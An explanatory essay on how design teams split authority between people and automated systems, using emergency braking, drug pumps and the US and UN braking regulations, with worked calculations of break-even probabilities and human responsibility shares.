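# Dividing responsibility between people and AI systems, and when a machine may have the final say

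## What it means to give a machine the final say

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car when it predicts a collision and the driver has not braked, or has not braked hard enough. Suppose a driver glances at the mirror just as the traffic ahead stops. The car's sensors detect the shrinking gap, and the car brakes before the driver looks back at the road. For a second or so, the car is doing something the driver did not choose and does not yet understand.

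In most automated systems, the machine calculates, warns or recommends, and a person makes the final decision, mainly because a person can be held responsible for it and can handle cases the designers did not foresee. The usual exception is when a life is at stake and a person would be too slow to save it, as in emergency braking. Designers of aircraft, nuclear reactors, implanted heart devices and AI agents must decide whether their own case falls under the rule or the exception.

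The question of whether the driver or the car was "in control" during that second combines four questions that can have different answers.

One is who starts the action. Here it was the car. But starting an action does not mean having the final say, since a person may stop what a machine starts, and vice versa.

Whether a machine has the final say depends partly on who can override it. A person overrides a machine by stopping or cancelling what it is doing at that moment. One carmaker might let the driver cancel automatic braking by pressing the accelerator, while another might program the car to keep braking whatever the driver does with the pedals. Both cars start braking in the same way, but only the first lets the driver overrule it. Whoever's choice prevails in a disagreement has final authority, which some writers call "ultimate control".

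A person can also deactivate an automatic function, which means switching it off in advance so that it does not act at all. A driver who can deactivate the braking system before a journey, but cannot override it on the road, decides whether the system is on but cannot cancel a particular stop. Deactivation does not require quick reactions, but it removes the braking the driver would have welcomed along with the braking the driver would have cancelled.

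The last question is who answers for the result. Suppose the road was clear after all, and the car behind hit the one that braked. The driver did not choose to brake. Engineers chose the conditions for braking, perhaps years earlier, and a company sold the car. A court could still hold the driver liable, and whether that seems fair depends a good deal on whether the driver could have stopped the braking or switched the system off.

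### Dividing the work

Final authority is one part of function allocation, the design problem of deciding which tasks a person does and which a machine does. Research on it began with air traffic. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a group of ten psychologists said they believed people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large and long-lasting memory, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general rule) and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, calculating, and doing many things at once.

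By these lists, the machine is better suited to braking the car quickly and forcefully, but a person seemed in 1951 to be better suited to recognising that the thing in the road is a plastic bag, or guessing that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. If there were plenty of time to brake, a designer could have the person identify the obstacle and the machine press the brake. In an emergency that split fails, because the machine has to wait for the slower person before it can brake.

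The lists have aged, and Fitts himself came to doubt them. De Winter and Dodou recount in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011) that he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. They concede that by 2011 computers could beat people at chess and, under certain conditions, at recognising faces. Machines have since taken over many more of the tasks the lists assigned to people. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a simple statement of the broadly true idea that designers automate what machines do better.

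A more serious objection is that giving a task to a machine can change how the person behaves. In *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations*, Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019) write that the lists encouraged engineers to think of replacing people with computers. They cite earlier critics of the idea that a machine can be added to a fixed workflow without changing the rest. A driver whose car brakes by itself, for example, may come to watch the road less closely. If so, a test that compared the machine with an attentive driver no longer reflects how the driver behaves.

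Fitts and his co-authors doubted that people could watch an automatic system for long periods and then take over sensibly when it failed. Watching is dull, and an air traffic controller who has not been following the traffic cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency. They concluded that, in general, machines should monitor people. They wanted equipment that would make it impossible for anyone in the air or on the ground to break basic safety rules, for instance by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Their precedent was the railways, which had long relied on people to expedite trains and mainly on automatic machinery to watch for collisions.

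That proposal to give machines final authority was made 75 years ago, and it was based more on human inattention and error than on speed. It was contentious even then. Morris Viteles, the committee chairman who wrote the foreword, expected readers to question it.

### Levels and stages of automation

Even when we know whether a person or a machine is better at a task, we still have to decide what should happen when they disagree. A scale from undersea engineering comes closer to answering that question. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) covers underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance with a computer's help. Its ten levels of automation run from a person working alone to a computer working alone. Shneiderman (2020) reprints the scale in its usual wording in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, but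 objects that it treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. A condensed version follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
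| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

At level 5, the braking car would display a proposal to brake and wait for the driver to agree. At level 6, it would announce that it was about to brake and give the driver, say, one second to refuse. This step is larger than it looks, because at level 6 silence counts as consent. A driver who was looking in the mirror and didn't answer would hit the obstacle at level 5, but at level 6 the car would brake.

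At level 7 the car brakes first and then informs the driver, perhaps with a light on the dashboard. At level 10 the car brakes regardless of what the driver does. Pressing the accelerator has no effect, and the driver may never learn why the car stopped.

The scale is good at showing who starts an action and on what terms, but it is less useful for the other questions. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ in what the person learns, and their wording doesn't specify what the person can stop. A car that brakes without asking but releases the brakes when the driver presses the accelerator has no obvious place on the scale, because the car acts on its own, as at level 7, but the driver still has final authority. None of the ten levels covers deactivation or who is responsible for the result.

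A system may also be highly automated in one respect and barely automated in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the car, radar and cameras measure the gap, and software estimates how likely the car is to hit what is ahead. A rule then determines whether that likelihood is high enough to justify braking. If it is, a pump or motor applies the brakes.

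Each stage can have its own level of automation. A system that only warns of a collision automates the first two stages and leaves the others to the driver. Anti-lock brakes, which ease the pressure when a wheel is about to lock, leave the decision to brake to the driver and automate how the car carries it out. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) automates all four stages.

Final authority concerns the last two stages, deciding and acting, but the first two affect how useful that authority is. A person who holds a veto but knows the situation only through the machine's analysis can hardly catch a mistake in that analysis.

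### The break-even probability

A car's automatic braking system must sometimes either brake or hold back when danger is likely but not certain. It can fail to act when there is danger, which is called a missed activation, or act when there is none, which is called a false activation. Making the system brake more readily reduces missed activations but adds false ones, so the designer needs some way of trading one against the other.

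Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *L* be the loss if the danger is real and the car waits, and *F* the loss if the car brakes and there was no danger: a jolt, a fright, perhaps a collision from behind. Waiting does harm only when the danger is real, so its expected harm is *pL*. Braking, on the simplest assumptions, does harm only when there was no danger, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F*. Braking is the better choice when

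(1 − *p*)*F* < *pL*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *L*), and therefore

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the probability of real danger above which acting does less expected harm than waiting. If a missed activation is 20 times as bad as a false one (*L* = 20, *F* = 1), the break-even probability is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At a 10% probability of danger, waiting has an expected harm of 2.0 and braking 0.9. At 2%, waiting does less expected harm, 0.4 compared with 0.98 for braking. If the two errors are equally bad, the break-even probability is 50%, and the machine should act only when danger is more likely than not.

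In cases right at the low threshold of 4.8%, the car will brake for nothing 20 times for every crash it prevents, and braking will still do no more harm than waiting. A false activation is therefore not in itself evidence of bad design. But a driver who experiences many of them may turn the system off and lose its protection.

The formula depends on three assumptions that may not hold. The first is that acting averts the whole loss, but late braking may only soften a crash. If braking averts a share *a* of the loss, the break-even probability becomes *F* / (*F* + *aL*). With *a* at one half, the 4.8% in the example rises to 1/11, or about 9.1%.

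The formula also works only if someone can put both harms on one scale, which is hard even when one is a death and the other a bruise. The harms may also fall on different people. For example, braking may save a pedestrian but injure the driver behind. The formula adds up these harms without considering who bears them.

The estimate of *p* also has to be roughly accurate. Suppose the software estimates the danger at 6% in situations where it is really 3%. With *L* = 20 and *F* = 1, the car will brake, even though the expected harm is 0.97 from braking and only 0.60 from waiting. When the threshold is this low, an error of a few percentage points is enough to lead to the wrong choice.

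So far the calculation shows when a machine should act. Whether the choice should belong to the machine at all is a comparison between the machine's errors and the person's. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed making it by expected value, from each side's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how often failures occur. If correct decisions count as zero, the expected harm per situation, for a person or a machine, is

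*qmL* + (1 − *q*)*fF*

where *q* is the share of situations that are dangerous, *m* the share of dangers missed, and *f* the share of safe situations in which the person or machine acts needlessly.

In an invented example, one situation in a hundred is dangerous, with *L* = 20 and *F* = 1 as before. The driver misses 10% of dangers and brakes needlessly in 0.5% of safe situations. The machine misses only 2% of dangers but brakes needlessly in 3% of safe situations. The driver's expected harm is about 0.025 and the machine's is about 0.034. The driver does better despite missing five times as many dangers, because safe situations are so common that the machine's needless braking adds up. If engineers cut the machine's needless braking to 1%, its expected harm drops to about 0.014 and it does better than the driver.

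### Time and the value of a veto

The driver's rate of misses depends on how much time the driver has to respond, but that comparison treats it as fixed. When dangers arise too late for any driver to respond, the driver misses all of them, and in the example the harm from missed dangers alone rises to 0.20. This is about six times the total harm done by the machine in its original form, including needless braking. The same machine can therefore do more harm than the driver when dangers develop slowly and much less when they develop quickly.

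A veto, too, is useful only if the person can perceive what is happening, judge it and act before the harm occurs. Fitts noted that even under ideal conditions a person needs more than a tenth of a second to begin moving a control after a signal, and that ordinary work takes longer. He cited a 1947 experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see either the instruments or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. Pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin a movement when they saw the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they saw the ground. Unlike a driver whose attention is elsewhere, these pilots knew that a task was coming. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 20 metres in 1.55 seconds.

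A level 6 car that allowed one second for a veto would have begun braking before the average pilot in that experiment had moved. A longer window gives the person more time, but the car keeps closing on the obstacle while it waits, so braking averts less of the loss. If the danger is fast enough, no window works, because the crash would happen before a person could make a considered decision to veto.

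The lack of time for a person to approve an action is an argument against requiring permission beforehand, but a weaker argument against allowing an override. A driver who had no time to approve automatic braking may see two seconds later that the road is clear and want to release the brakes before the car stops in a fast lane. The driver can interrupt braking because it takes time, but nobody can reverse an airbag, which inflates in an instant. Shneiderman groups airbags with anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as devices that leave no time for human intervention. He argues that because failures in these applications do so much harm, the devices need extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring once large numbers of people use them.

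## How design teams divide responsibility, and why people usually keep the final decision

Most automated systems can work more slowly than an airbag. A program that recommends a medical treatment leaves time for someone to read the recommendation, question it and decide. Teams that design such systems usually start with the rule that a person has final authority, then work out who is responsible for what.

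Carol Smith, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, studies how people and machines work together. In 2019 she developed one version of the rule as a framework for teams building AI systems. Smith (2022) describes its four principles in *Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences*. An AI system should be accountable to people, and its designers should think ahead about the harm and good it might do. The system should respect people and protect their data, and it should be easy to use and honest about its limits.

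The division of responsibility is part of accountability. People keep "ultimate control", including the ability to monitor and control risk, and they are responsible for final decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life, health or reputation. Any significant decision the system makes must come with an explanation, and people must be able to override, appeal against and reverse it.

The team also has to define explicitly which responsibilities belong to the system and which to people. Smith's example is SmartPackage, an imaginary app that tracks home deliveries. Its designers must specify whether the app or the customer adds new purchases to the list, and which of them decides when to send an alert. A customer who wrongly assumes that the app adds purchases by itself will miss parcels. On a hospital ward, the same kind of misunderstanding could leave a patient without a drug.

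The framework comes with a checklist. In an interview with O'Neill (2020), *What Can Carol Smith’s Ethical AI Work at the DoD Teach Us*, Smith explained that the checklist helps teams discuss how people will control the system, and when control will pass from a person to the machine and back. She wants teams to have those discussions at the start of a project, because some design decisions are hard to change later.

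Automatic emergency braking fits this framework awkwardly, because it can determine whether someone lives and nobody in the car makes the decision at the time. Smith's stated rules include no exception for emergencies. In the interview, while discussing how to prevent vehicle crashes, she treated automatic stops as an open problem because stopping can create its own risks. She also remarked that designers think through such situations long before they happen. On that view, the engineers who set the braking threshold make the final decision in advance for a whole class of emergencies. This stretches the meaning of "final decision" considerably, since they cannot see the particular situation in which the car brakes.

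### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman argues that a team can automate tasks without taking any control away from people, although Smith's rule could suggest otherwise. He treats human control and automation as two separate dimensions, so a design can be high or low on each, and he illustrates the four combinations with pumps that give hospital patients pain relief.

A simple drip that delivers a fixed amount of morphine has little automation and little human control. A pump that sets doses automatically, based on the time of day and readings from body sensors, has high automation and low human control, and its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. Giving the patient a trigger to squeeze for each dose increases human control with little automation. That design needs an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action under set conditions. It typically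 blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes after each one and limits the total over 1 to 4 hours.

Shneiderman prefers a pump that is high on both dimensions. The patient squeezes the trigger, software chooses a suitable dose for that patient and illness, and the pump prevents overdoses and explains its limits. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

A person can have high control in this sense without having final authority. The patient with the preferred pump has much more influence than the patient on the drip, but can't override the pump if it blocks another dose.

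Shneiderman thinks some systems should be high on only one of the two dimensions, human control and automation. People who play the piano or ride a bicycle want to do it themselves. At the other extreme is a "rapid action" region of high automation and low human control for devices such as airbags, and he places defensive weapons there too. But he also lists the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, among the disasters of excessive autonomy. A missile defence may have to fire before a person can decide, but that does not show it is reliable enough to fire on its own.

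His warning about excessive automation also covers systems that leave people uninformed, such as the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manual did not describe the automatic system that pushed the plane's nose down. He cites the US National Transportation Safety Board, which cautioned in its report on a fatal 2016 Tesla crash against introducing automation "because we can" without enough thought for the people using it.

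Excessive human control is dangerous too, because it leaves people free to make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman gives examples of machines that prevent such mistakes. A breathalyser connected to the ignition stops a drunk driver from starting the car. Aircraft interlocks prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. A self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked while it is hotter than 600°F (about 315°C).

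In these cases the machine has final authority even though the person may have plenty of time to object, so speed cannot be the only justification for letting a machine overrule a person. The designers do not trust the person's judgment at that moment, or they can think of almost no good reason for the action the machine blocks. A sensor can detect the danger fairly simply, and a wrong refusal usually does little harm. This arrangement is close to what Fitts and his colleagues wanted for air traffic in 1951.

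### The reasons for a human decision, and the replies

If a machine may sometimes overrule people, the rule that people usually keep the final decision needs a better defence than habit. One reason for the rule is that somebody has to answer for a bad outcome, and a program can't be imprisoned. Smith told O'Neill that the responsibility for a soldier's decision should stay with the soldier, because an AI system "doesn't have rights and responsibilities".

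Holding people accountable may also make them more careful. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes research in which making participants accountable for their performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Knowing more about AI helped less reliably. In a study of software that advises clinicians, people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on the software too heavily, more so than novices or experts did.

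Accountability can make people check more carefully only if they have the time and information to do so. Otherwise, they are blamed for harm they could not have prevented. Critics call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* gives the example of accidents in partly automated cars, where the driver is supposed to handle whatever the system cannot but often can't realistically intervene in time. Someone who wasn't present can also be held accountable, as a manufacturer can be for an airbag.

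People can also handle cases that the designers did not foresee. Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks from internet searches, did well at first, but its programmers had not anticipated changes in Google's search algorithms and in how people searched. Google withdrew the website after two years. In *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, Smith (2022) listed judgment, taking context into account and responding to change among the activities at which people were still better. Machines have improved a great deal since then, and her list may become outdated, as Fitts's did. But the argument holds even if people are not better overall, as long as they sometimes notice what the designers left out.

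An unusual case may be just as hard for the person as for the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, observe that designers often keep people in the loop to handle unexpected events even when those people may be unable to. A doctor who can examine the patient has a good chance of catching a mistaken recommendation, but an operator who sees only a screen fed by the machine's own sensors has a much poorer chance and may also cancel correct actions.

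Some decisions depend on values as well as facts. The break-even probability for emergency braking, for example, depends on how much worse a missed activation is than a false one, and no sensor can measure that. Someone has to make that judgment, and it is not obvious that it should be a programmer. Douer and Meyer point out that the threshold at which a weapon system classifies something as a target reflects how its designers weighed the benefits and drawbacks, and the operator may weigh them differently.

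People can make a value judgment, though, without making each decision that follows from it. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) discusses the principle that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, to pursue goals that humans have chosen. Many people let Google Maps choose their route but would not let a car choose their destination. Likewise, a driver who understands how readily a car brakes and still buys it has arguably already made the important decision.

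That reply is a good one for the driver, but it is much weaker for the pedestrian or the driver behind, because they delegated nothing. If the machine is to weigh their safety against the driver's, its authority must come from something else, such as a law or a public regulator.

The last reason is that people need someone to appeal to. Someone harmed by an automated decision may have evidence the machine never received, and needs to present it to a person who can change the result. Some laws require human review partly for this reason. In *Human-Centered AI*, Smith's colleagues Van Deusen and Dzombak (2021) also ask designers to make AI systems' significant decisions open to appeal and reversal.

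But people can hear appeals without making the first decision. A machine could decide routine cases, perhaps leaving people more time for each appeal than if they had to approve everything. An appeal helps only if someone can still repair the harm, which is impossible when a patient has died of an overdose. In other cases repair is possible. Shneiderman notes that when high-frequency trading algorithms caused sudden crashes in financial markets, managers with adequate records of the trades could often repair the damage.

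These reasons matter little if the person has authority only on paper. Someone with no time to think cannot handle an unforeseen case, and a reviewer who cannot see the evidence is little use to the person appealing. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn policymakers about the "MABA-MABA trap" of trying to deal with an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person. The name comes from lists, like Fitts's, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The added person may be better than the machine at the task, but only under conditions that the job does not provide.

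### Measuring how much the person decides

Douer and Meyer use their responsibility quantification model, or ResQu, to try to measure how much a person with the final decision affects what happens. They call a person's actual contribution to outcomes causal responsibility, and distinguish it from the duties that come with a role, legal liability and moral responsibility.

Suppose we know everything the machine has produced in a case, but do not yet know what action will follow. If we can predict the action perfectly, the person adds nothing. If we are still uncertain, then in this model the remaining uncertainty comes from the person. Douer and Meyer measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has zero. In the simple case where the machine makes a recommendation and the person then chooses, the human share of responsibility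 is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

where *Z* is the final action and *Y* is the machine's recommendation. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the action before we know the recommendation, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The ratio is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of it.

For an invented example, let software check drug orders and recommend stopping half of them. A nurse makes the final decision, and follows 90% of the recommendations to stop an order and 90% of those to let one through. Overall the nurse stops half the orders, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, there is a 90% chance that the nurse follows it and a 10% chance that the nurse does not, which gives

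*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The nurse's share is therefore about 47%. If the nurse follows 99% of the recommendations, it drops to about 8%. If the nurse follows all of them, the share is zero, even though the hospital's rules still give the nurse the final decision.

A nurse who departs from the software in one case out of ten gets nearly half the responsibility because the figure is a share of the uncertainty, not of the cases. It also does not depend on whether the nurse's departures are wise. A nurse who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100%. One who checked every order carefully, found no mistakes and always agreed would score zero, the same as one who always agreed without looking. A hospital can use the measure to detect a decision-maker who has no effect, but not to decide whom to praise or blame.

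Douer and Meyer apply the model to a hypothetical weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and an operator always decides whether to fire. They assume the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and has some independent information. Even so, when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20%. When it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. A rational operator mostly defers to a much better machine, so having the final decision rarely changes the outcome.

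The operator's share rises again when the operator and the designers weigh errors very differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, it rises from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%, because the operator has reason to distrust recommendations that reflect the designers' priorities. This supports the argument from value judgments. If the machine is much more accurate, a veto matters more where people disagree with the designers' priorities.

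Douer and Meyer calculated these results and did not observe real operators. Their model also leaves out time. It can give the same human share of responsibility whether the operator must approve each shot or can only abort it. That may be about right when the operator has minutes to decide. But an operator with only one second may respond too late, and the system will then hold fire if it needs approval and shoot if it doesn't.

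### Matching responsibility to control

Douer and Meyer also describe a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an organisation gives someone a duty without the authority to carry it out. To avoid this, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Designers can either give the person more control or move some of the responsibility to whoever has that control. Douer and Meyer think that, as machines clearly surpass people at many critical functions, designers will have to choose between taking people out of the loop and limiting the automation. They fear that if designers compromise by keeping a person in the loop while machines become ever more capable, that person will be there mainly to satisfy regulations.

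Advocates of "meaningful human control" want people to have a real part in decisions. The phrase became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons, where it means that commanders and operators should have enough information to make conscious decisions and be able to intervene. TU Delft extends the idea to other systems and says designers should try to give developers and users enough knowledge, time and responsibility.

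The person with the final decision must be able to find out what the machine is doing and have some way to tell when it is wrong, preferably from information that does not come through the machine. They must also have enough time to use a veto, controls that work, and an employer who allows them to use those controls. A nurse who can stop a pump but expects a reprimand for doing so has less authority than a reader of the manual would think. The person should also know in advance that the decision is theirs.

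Designers still disagree about how firm the rule on overrides should be. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, want users to be able to override systems in every situation. They argue that people are always responsible for what the system does, even while the automation is in control, so people must be able to take full control of it. They add that people need the ability and time to monitor the machine and intervene, and that people overloaded by other tasks will take the blame for automated actions they could not have controlled.

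Jalaeian and colleagues argue that an override is not enough, because a machine can influence a person's judgment without taking over. They ask designers to help users break away from the machine's suggestion when it is wrong, and to make its interruptions no more forceful than necessary. On their scale, highlighting information is among the gentlest interventions, and taking control from the user is the most forceful.

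It is hard to apply "always" to an airbag. There the argument works better in reverse, because the driver cannot control the airbag and so the manufacturer should be responsible for it instead. Jalaeian and colleagues based their heuristics on a review of 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners. They call for evaluation in practice but have not yet tested whether systems that follow the heuristics are safer, so their demand for an override is a considered design principle rather than an experimental finding.

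### Dividing the work of a drug pump

The demand that "the user" should have an override is also ambiguous when a system has several users. The users of Shneiderman's preferred pain-relief pump include at least a patient, a nurse and a doctor. The table shows one way the pump's work could be divided, with an added function that stops the pump if a sensor detects dangerously slow breathing. The last column applies the principle that responsibility should match control, and does not describe any country's law.

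| Task | Who acts | Who can override | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe the drug and set its limits | Doctor | Another authorised doctor | The prescribing doctor |
| Enter the prescription in the pump | Nurse | A second nurse, who checks the entry | The nurses, and the hospital if it leaves no time for the check |
| Ask for a dose | Patient | Nurse, by pausing the pump | Nobody is at fault for asking; the hospital answers for explaining the trigger |
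| Choose the dose within the limits | Pump | Nurse, by pausing the pump; doctor, by setting a fixed dose | The manufacturer for the software; the doctor for the limits |
| Refuse a dose that comes too soon | Pump | Doctor, by changing the limit; not the patient | The doctor for the limit; the manufacturer if the pump misapplies it |
| Stop if breathing becomes dangerously slow | Pump | Nurse, by restarting it after examining the patient | The manufacturer for the detection; the nurse for the restart |
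| Watch all the pumps for faults | Control centre staff | Nurse at the bedside | The hospital |

When the pump refuses a dose, it has final authority over the patient but not over the doctor. This is mainly because a refusal leaves the patient in pain for some minutes, while an overdose could be fatal, so the break-even probability for refusing is low. Speed matters less, since a doctor could often consider the request within a few minutes. Letting the patient override the refusal would defeat its purpose. The patient can still call a nurse, who can ask the doctor to change the limit.

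Stopping the pump when a patient's breathing slows is closer to emergency braking. The nurse may be in another room, and the patient may be unconscious, so the pump acts first and the nurse decides afterwards whether to restart it. This works because stopping the drug is easy to undo, although an unnecessary stop leaves the patient in pain until the nurse arrives.

The nurse's responsibilities in the table also depend on conditions on the ward. Suppose one nurse looks after 20 patients at night, and the pumps keep stopping because their breathing sensors have slipped. The nurse has the authority to examine each patient before restarting a pump, but may not have the time. If the nurse restarts a pump without examining the patient and the patient dies, much of the responsibility belongs to the hospital, which decided how many nurses to employ, and to the manufacturer, which sold a sensor that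 slips.

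## Automatic emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts first, like the pump that stops when a patient's breathing slows, but it has far less time. People often cite it as the case where a machine should have "ultimate control". Whether the car has final authority depends on the country's rules and, in the United States, also on the carmaker.

### From the sensors to the brakes

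An AEB system repeats the same steps many times a second. Radar measures the distance to objects ahead and how quickly the car is closing on them, while a camera helps distinguish a van from a pedestrian or a road sign. Software tracks each object by matching the latest readings with earlier ones, so that it can recognise a series of separate echoes as one van moving at 20 km/h. The software also predicts the car's own path, because a parked van matters only if the car is heading for it.

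For each object in the path, the software estimates the time to collision. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), an international standard for AEB in cars and light vans, defines this as the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. If a car travelling at 50 km/h is 25 metres behind a van travelling at 20 km/h, it is closing at 8.3 metres a second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds.

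Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, can mislead. If two cars are travelling 12 metres apart at 80 km/h, the gap is not closing and the time to collision is infinite. When the car in front brakes hard, that time drops to a second or two almost at once. A good system therefore also estimates whether the vehicle ahead is slowing down.

When the time to collision falls below a first threshold, the car warns the driver with a sound and a light. Many systems then brake partially, which slows the car and jolts the driver to alert them. If the driver still hasn't responded and a crash looks almost certain, the system brakes fully. If the driver is braking too gently, it adds the missing force. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration made automatic emergency braking compulsory for future cars in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking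 Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which covers the warning, the automatic braking and the added force as parts of one system.

### What the machine gains by not waiting

A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a steady rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*² / 2*a*. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at about 9 m/s², so a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) stops in 13.9² / 18, or about 10.7 metres.

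A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and move a foot to the brake travels about 21 metres before the car begins to slow, and needs about 32 metres in all to stop. If the obstacle is further away than that, the driver can still stop in time. If it is nearer than about 11 metres, neither the driver nor the machine can. Between 11 and 32 metres, the machine can stop the car in time, but a driver who is only starting to react cannot.

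| Speed | Distance the machine needs | Distance the driver needs | Time to collision when the machine must brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 16 m | 0.5 s |
| 50 km/h | 11 m | 32 m | 0.8 s |
| 80 km/h | 27 m | 61 m | 1.2 s |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 85 m | 1.5 s |

At every speed, the machine's advantage is the driver's reaction time, 1.5 seconds here. But the last column, which is *v* / 2*a* for a stationary obstacle, grows in proportion to speed. At 100 km/h the car has to predict the crash twice as long before it would happen as at 50 km/h, which leaves more time for something to change and make the prediction wrong.

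Braking too late to prevent a crash still makes it less severe. If the car doing 50 km/h begins to brake only 8 metres from the obstacle, it hits at about 25 km/h, with a quarter of its original energy. The table slightly overstates the system's performance, since real brakes take a moment to reach full force and many roads are wet. At 5 m/s², the minimum braking the UN regulation requires the system to command, the same car would need 19 metres to stop.

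### Why designers brake late

Braking as soon as the gap shrinks to 32 metres would give the machine more room to stop, but it would also overrule good drivers every day. An attentive driver who slows comfortably for a queue of traffic, at about 3 m/s², starts braking at about the same distance. At that moment the sensors can't distinguish this driver from one who is reading a text message.

Waiting also gives other people time to remove the danger. The van ahead may turn off, and the pedestrian may stop at the kerb. Honda told NHTSA that a system could wrongly brake for a car parked on the right where the road bends to the left, because for a moment the parked car is straight ahead. NHTSA replied that a system with good enough sensors can work out the shape of the road and receives more data as it gets closer to the parked car.

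At high speed, the driver's option to steer makes it harder to decide when the system should brake. Suppose a car must move 2 metres sideways to pass an obstacle. In a sharp swerve, with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², this takes √(2 × 2 / 5), or about 0.9 seconds, at any speed. To stop short of the obstacle, a car travelling at about 58 km/h must start braking 0.9 seconds before it would hit, and a faster car must start earlier. Above that speed, a driver may therefore still be able to swerve round the obstacle when it is too late to stop. A system that waits until swerving would no longer work will hit the obstacle, while one that brakes early enough to stop will sometimes brake when the driver was about to steer.

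Carmakers made this objection to the US rule. NHTSA answered that a swerve works only if another lane has room and the driver can handle the car at that speed. This is a fair point about ordinary drivers, few of whom have ever practised an emergency swerve, but the conflict remains for drivers who could have swerved successfully.

A warning before automatic braking gives the driver little time to act first. For collisions too fast for the car to avoid entirely, the United Nations regulation requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before braking, if the system can predict the crash that early. With the minimum warning, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond will still be reacting when the brakes come on.

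### Whether the driver can overrule the car

Under the UN regulation, the driver has final authority. Carmakers must give the driver a way to interrupt both the warning and the braking. The driver may do so through any deliberate action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as steering, pressing the accelerator hard or operating the indicator, and the carmaker must list the actions its car will respond to. This means a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake can also cancel the braking.

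The regulation also allows an off switch, but it must require at least two deliberate actions and must not work above 10 km/h. AEB must come back on the next time the car starts.

The US standard, FMVSS 127, is much stricter about deactivation. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), bars carmakers from providing a control that puts AEB into a mode in which it no longer meets the standard. The exceptions are narrow. A police vehicle may have a secure switch for turning AEB off, and AEB may turn off in low-range four-wheel drive, in a towing mode, or when another system that would interfere with it is running.

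NHTSA explains in the rule's preamble why it allows so few exceptions. Industry groups had asked for an off switch like the one the UN regulation allows, partly to placate drivers annoyed by needless braking. The agency replied that a switch would reduce the safety benefits and that poor systems should be fixed through better engineering. It rejected one supplier group's description of AEB as an "assist function" that drivers should be free to turn off. But it accepted that police sometimes need to ram a suspect's car or drive in tight formation. It expected a car towing a trailer without brakes, which might jackknife in an emergency stop, to detect the trailer and turn off AEB automatically.

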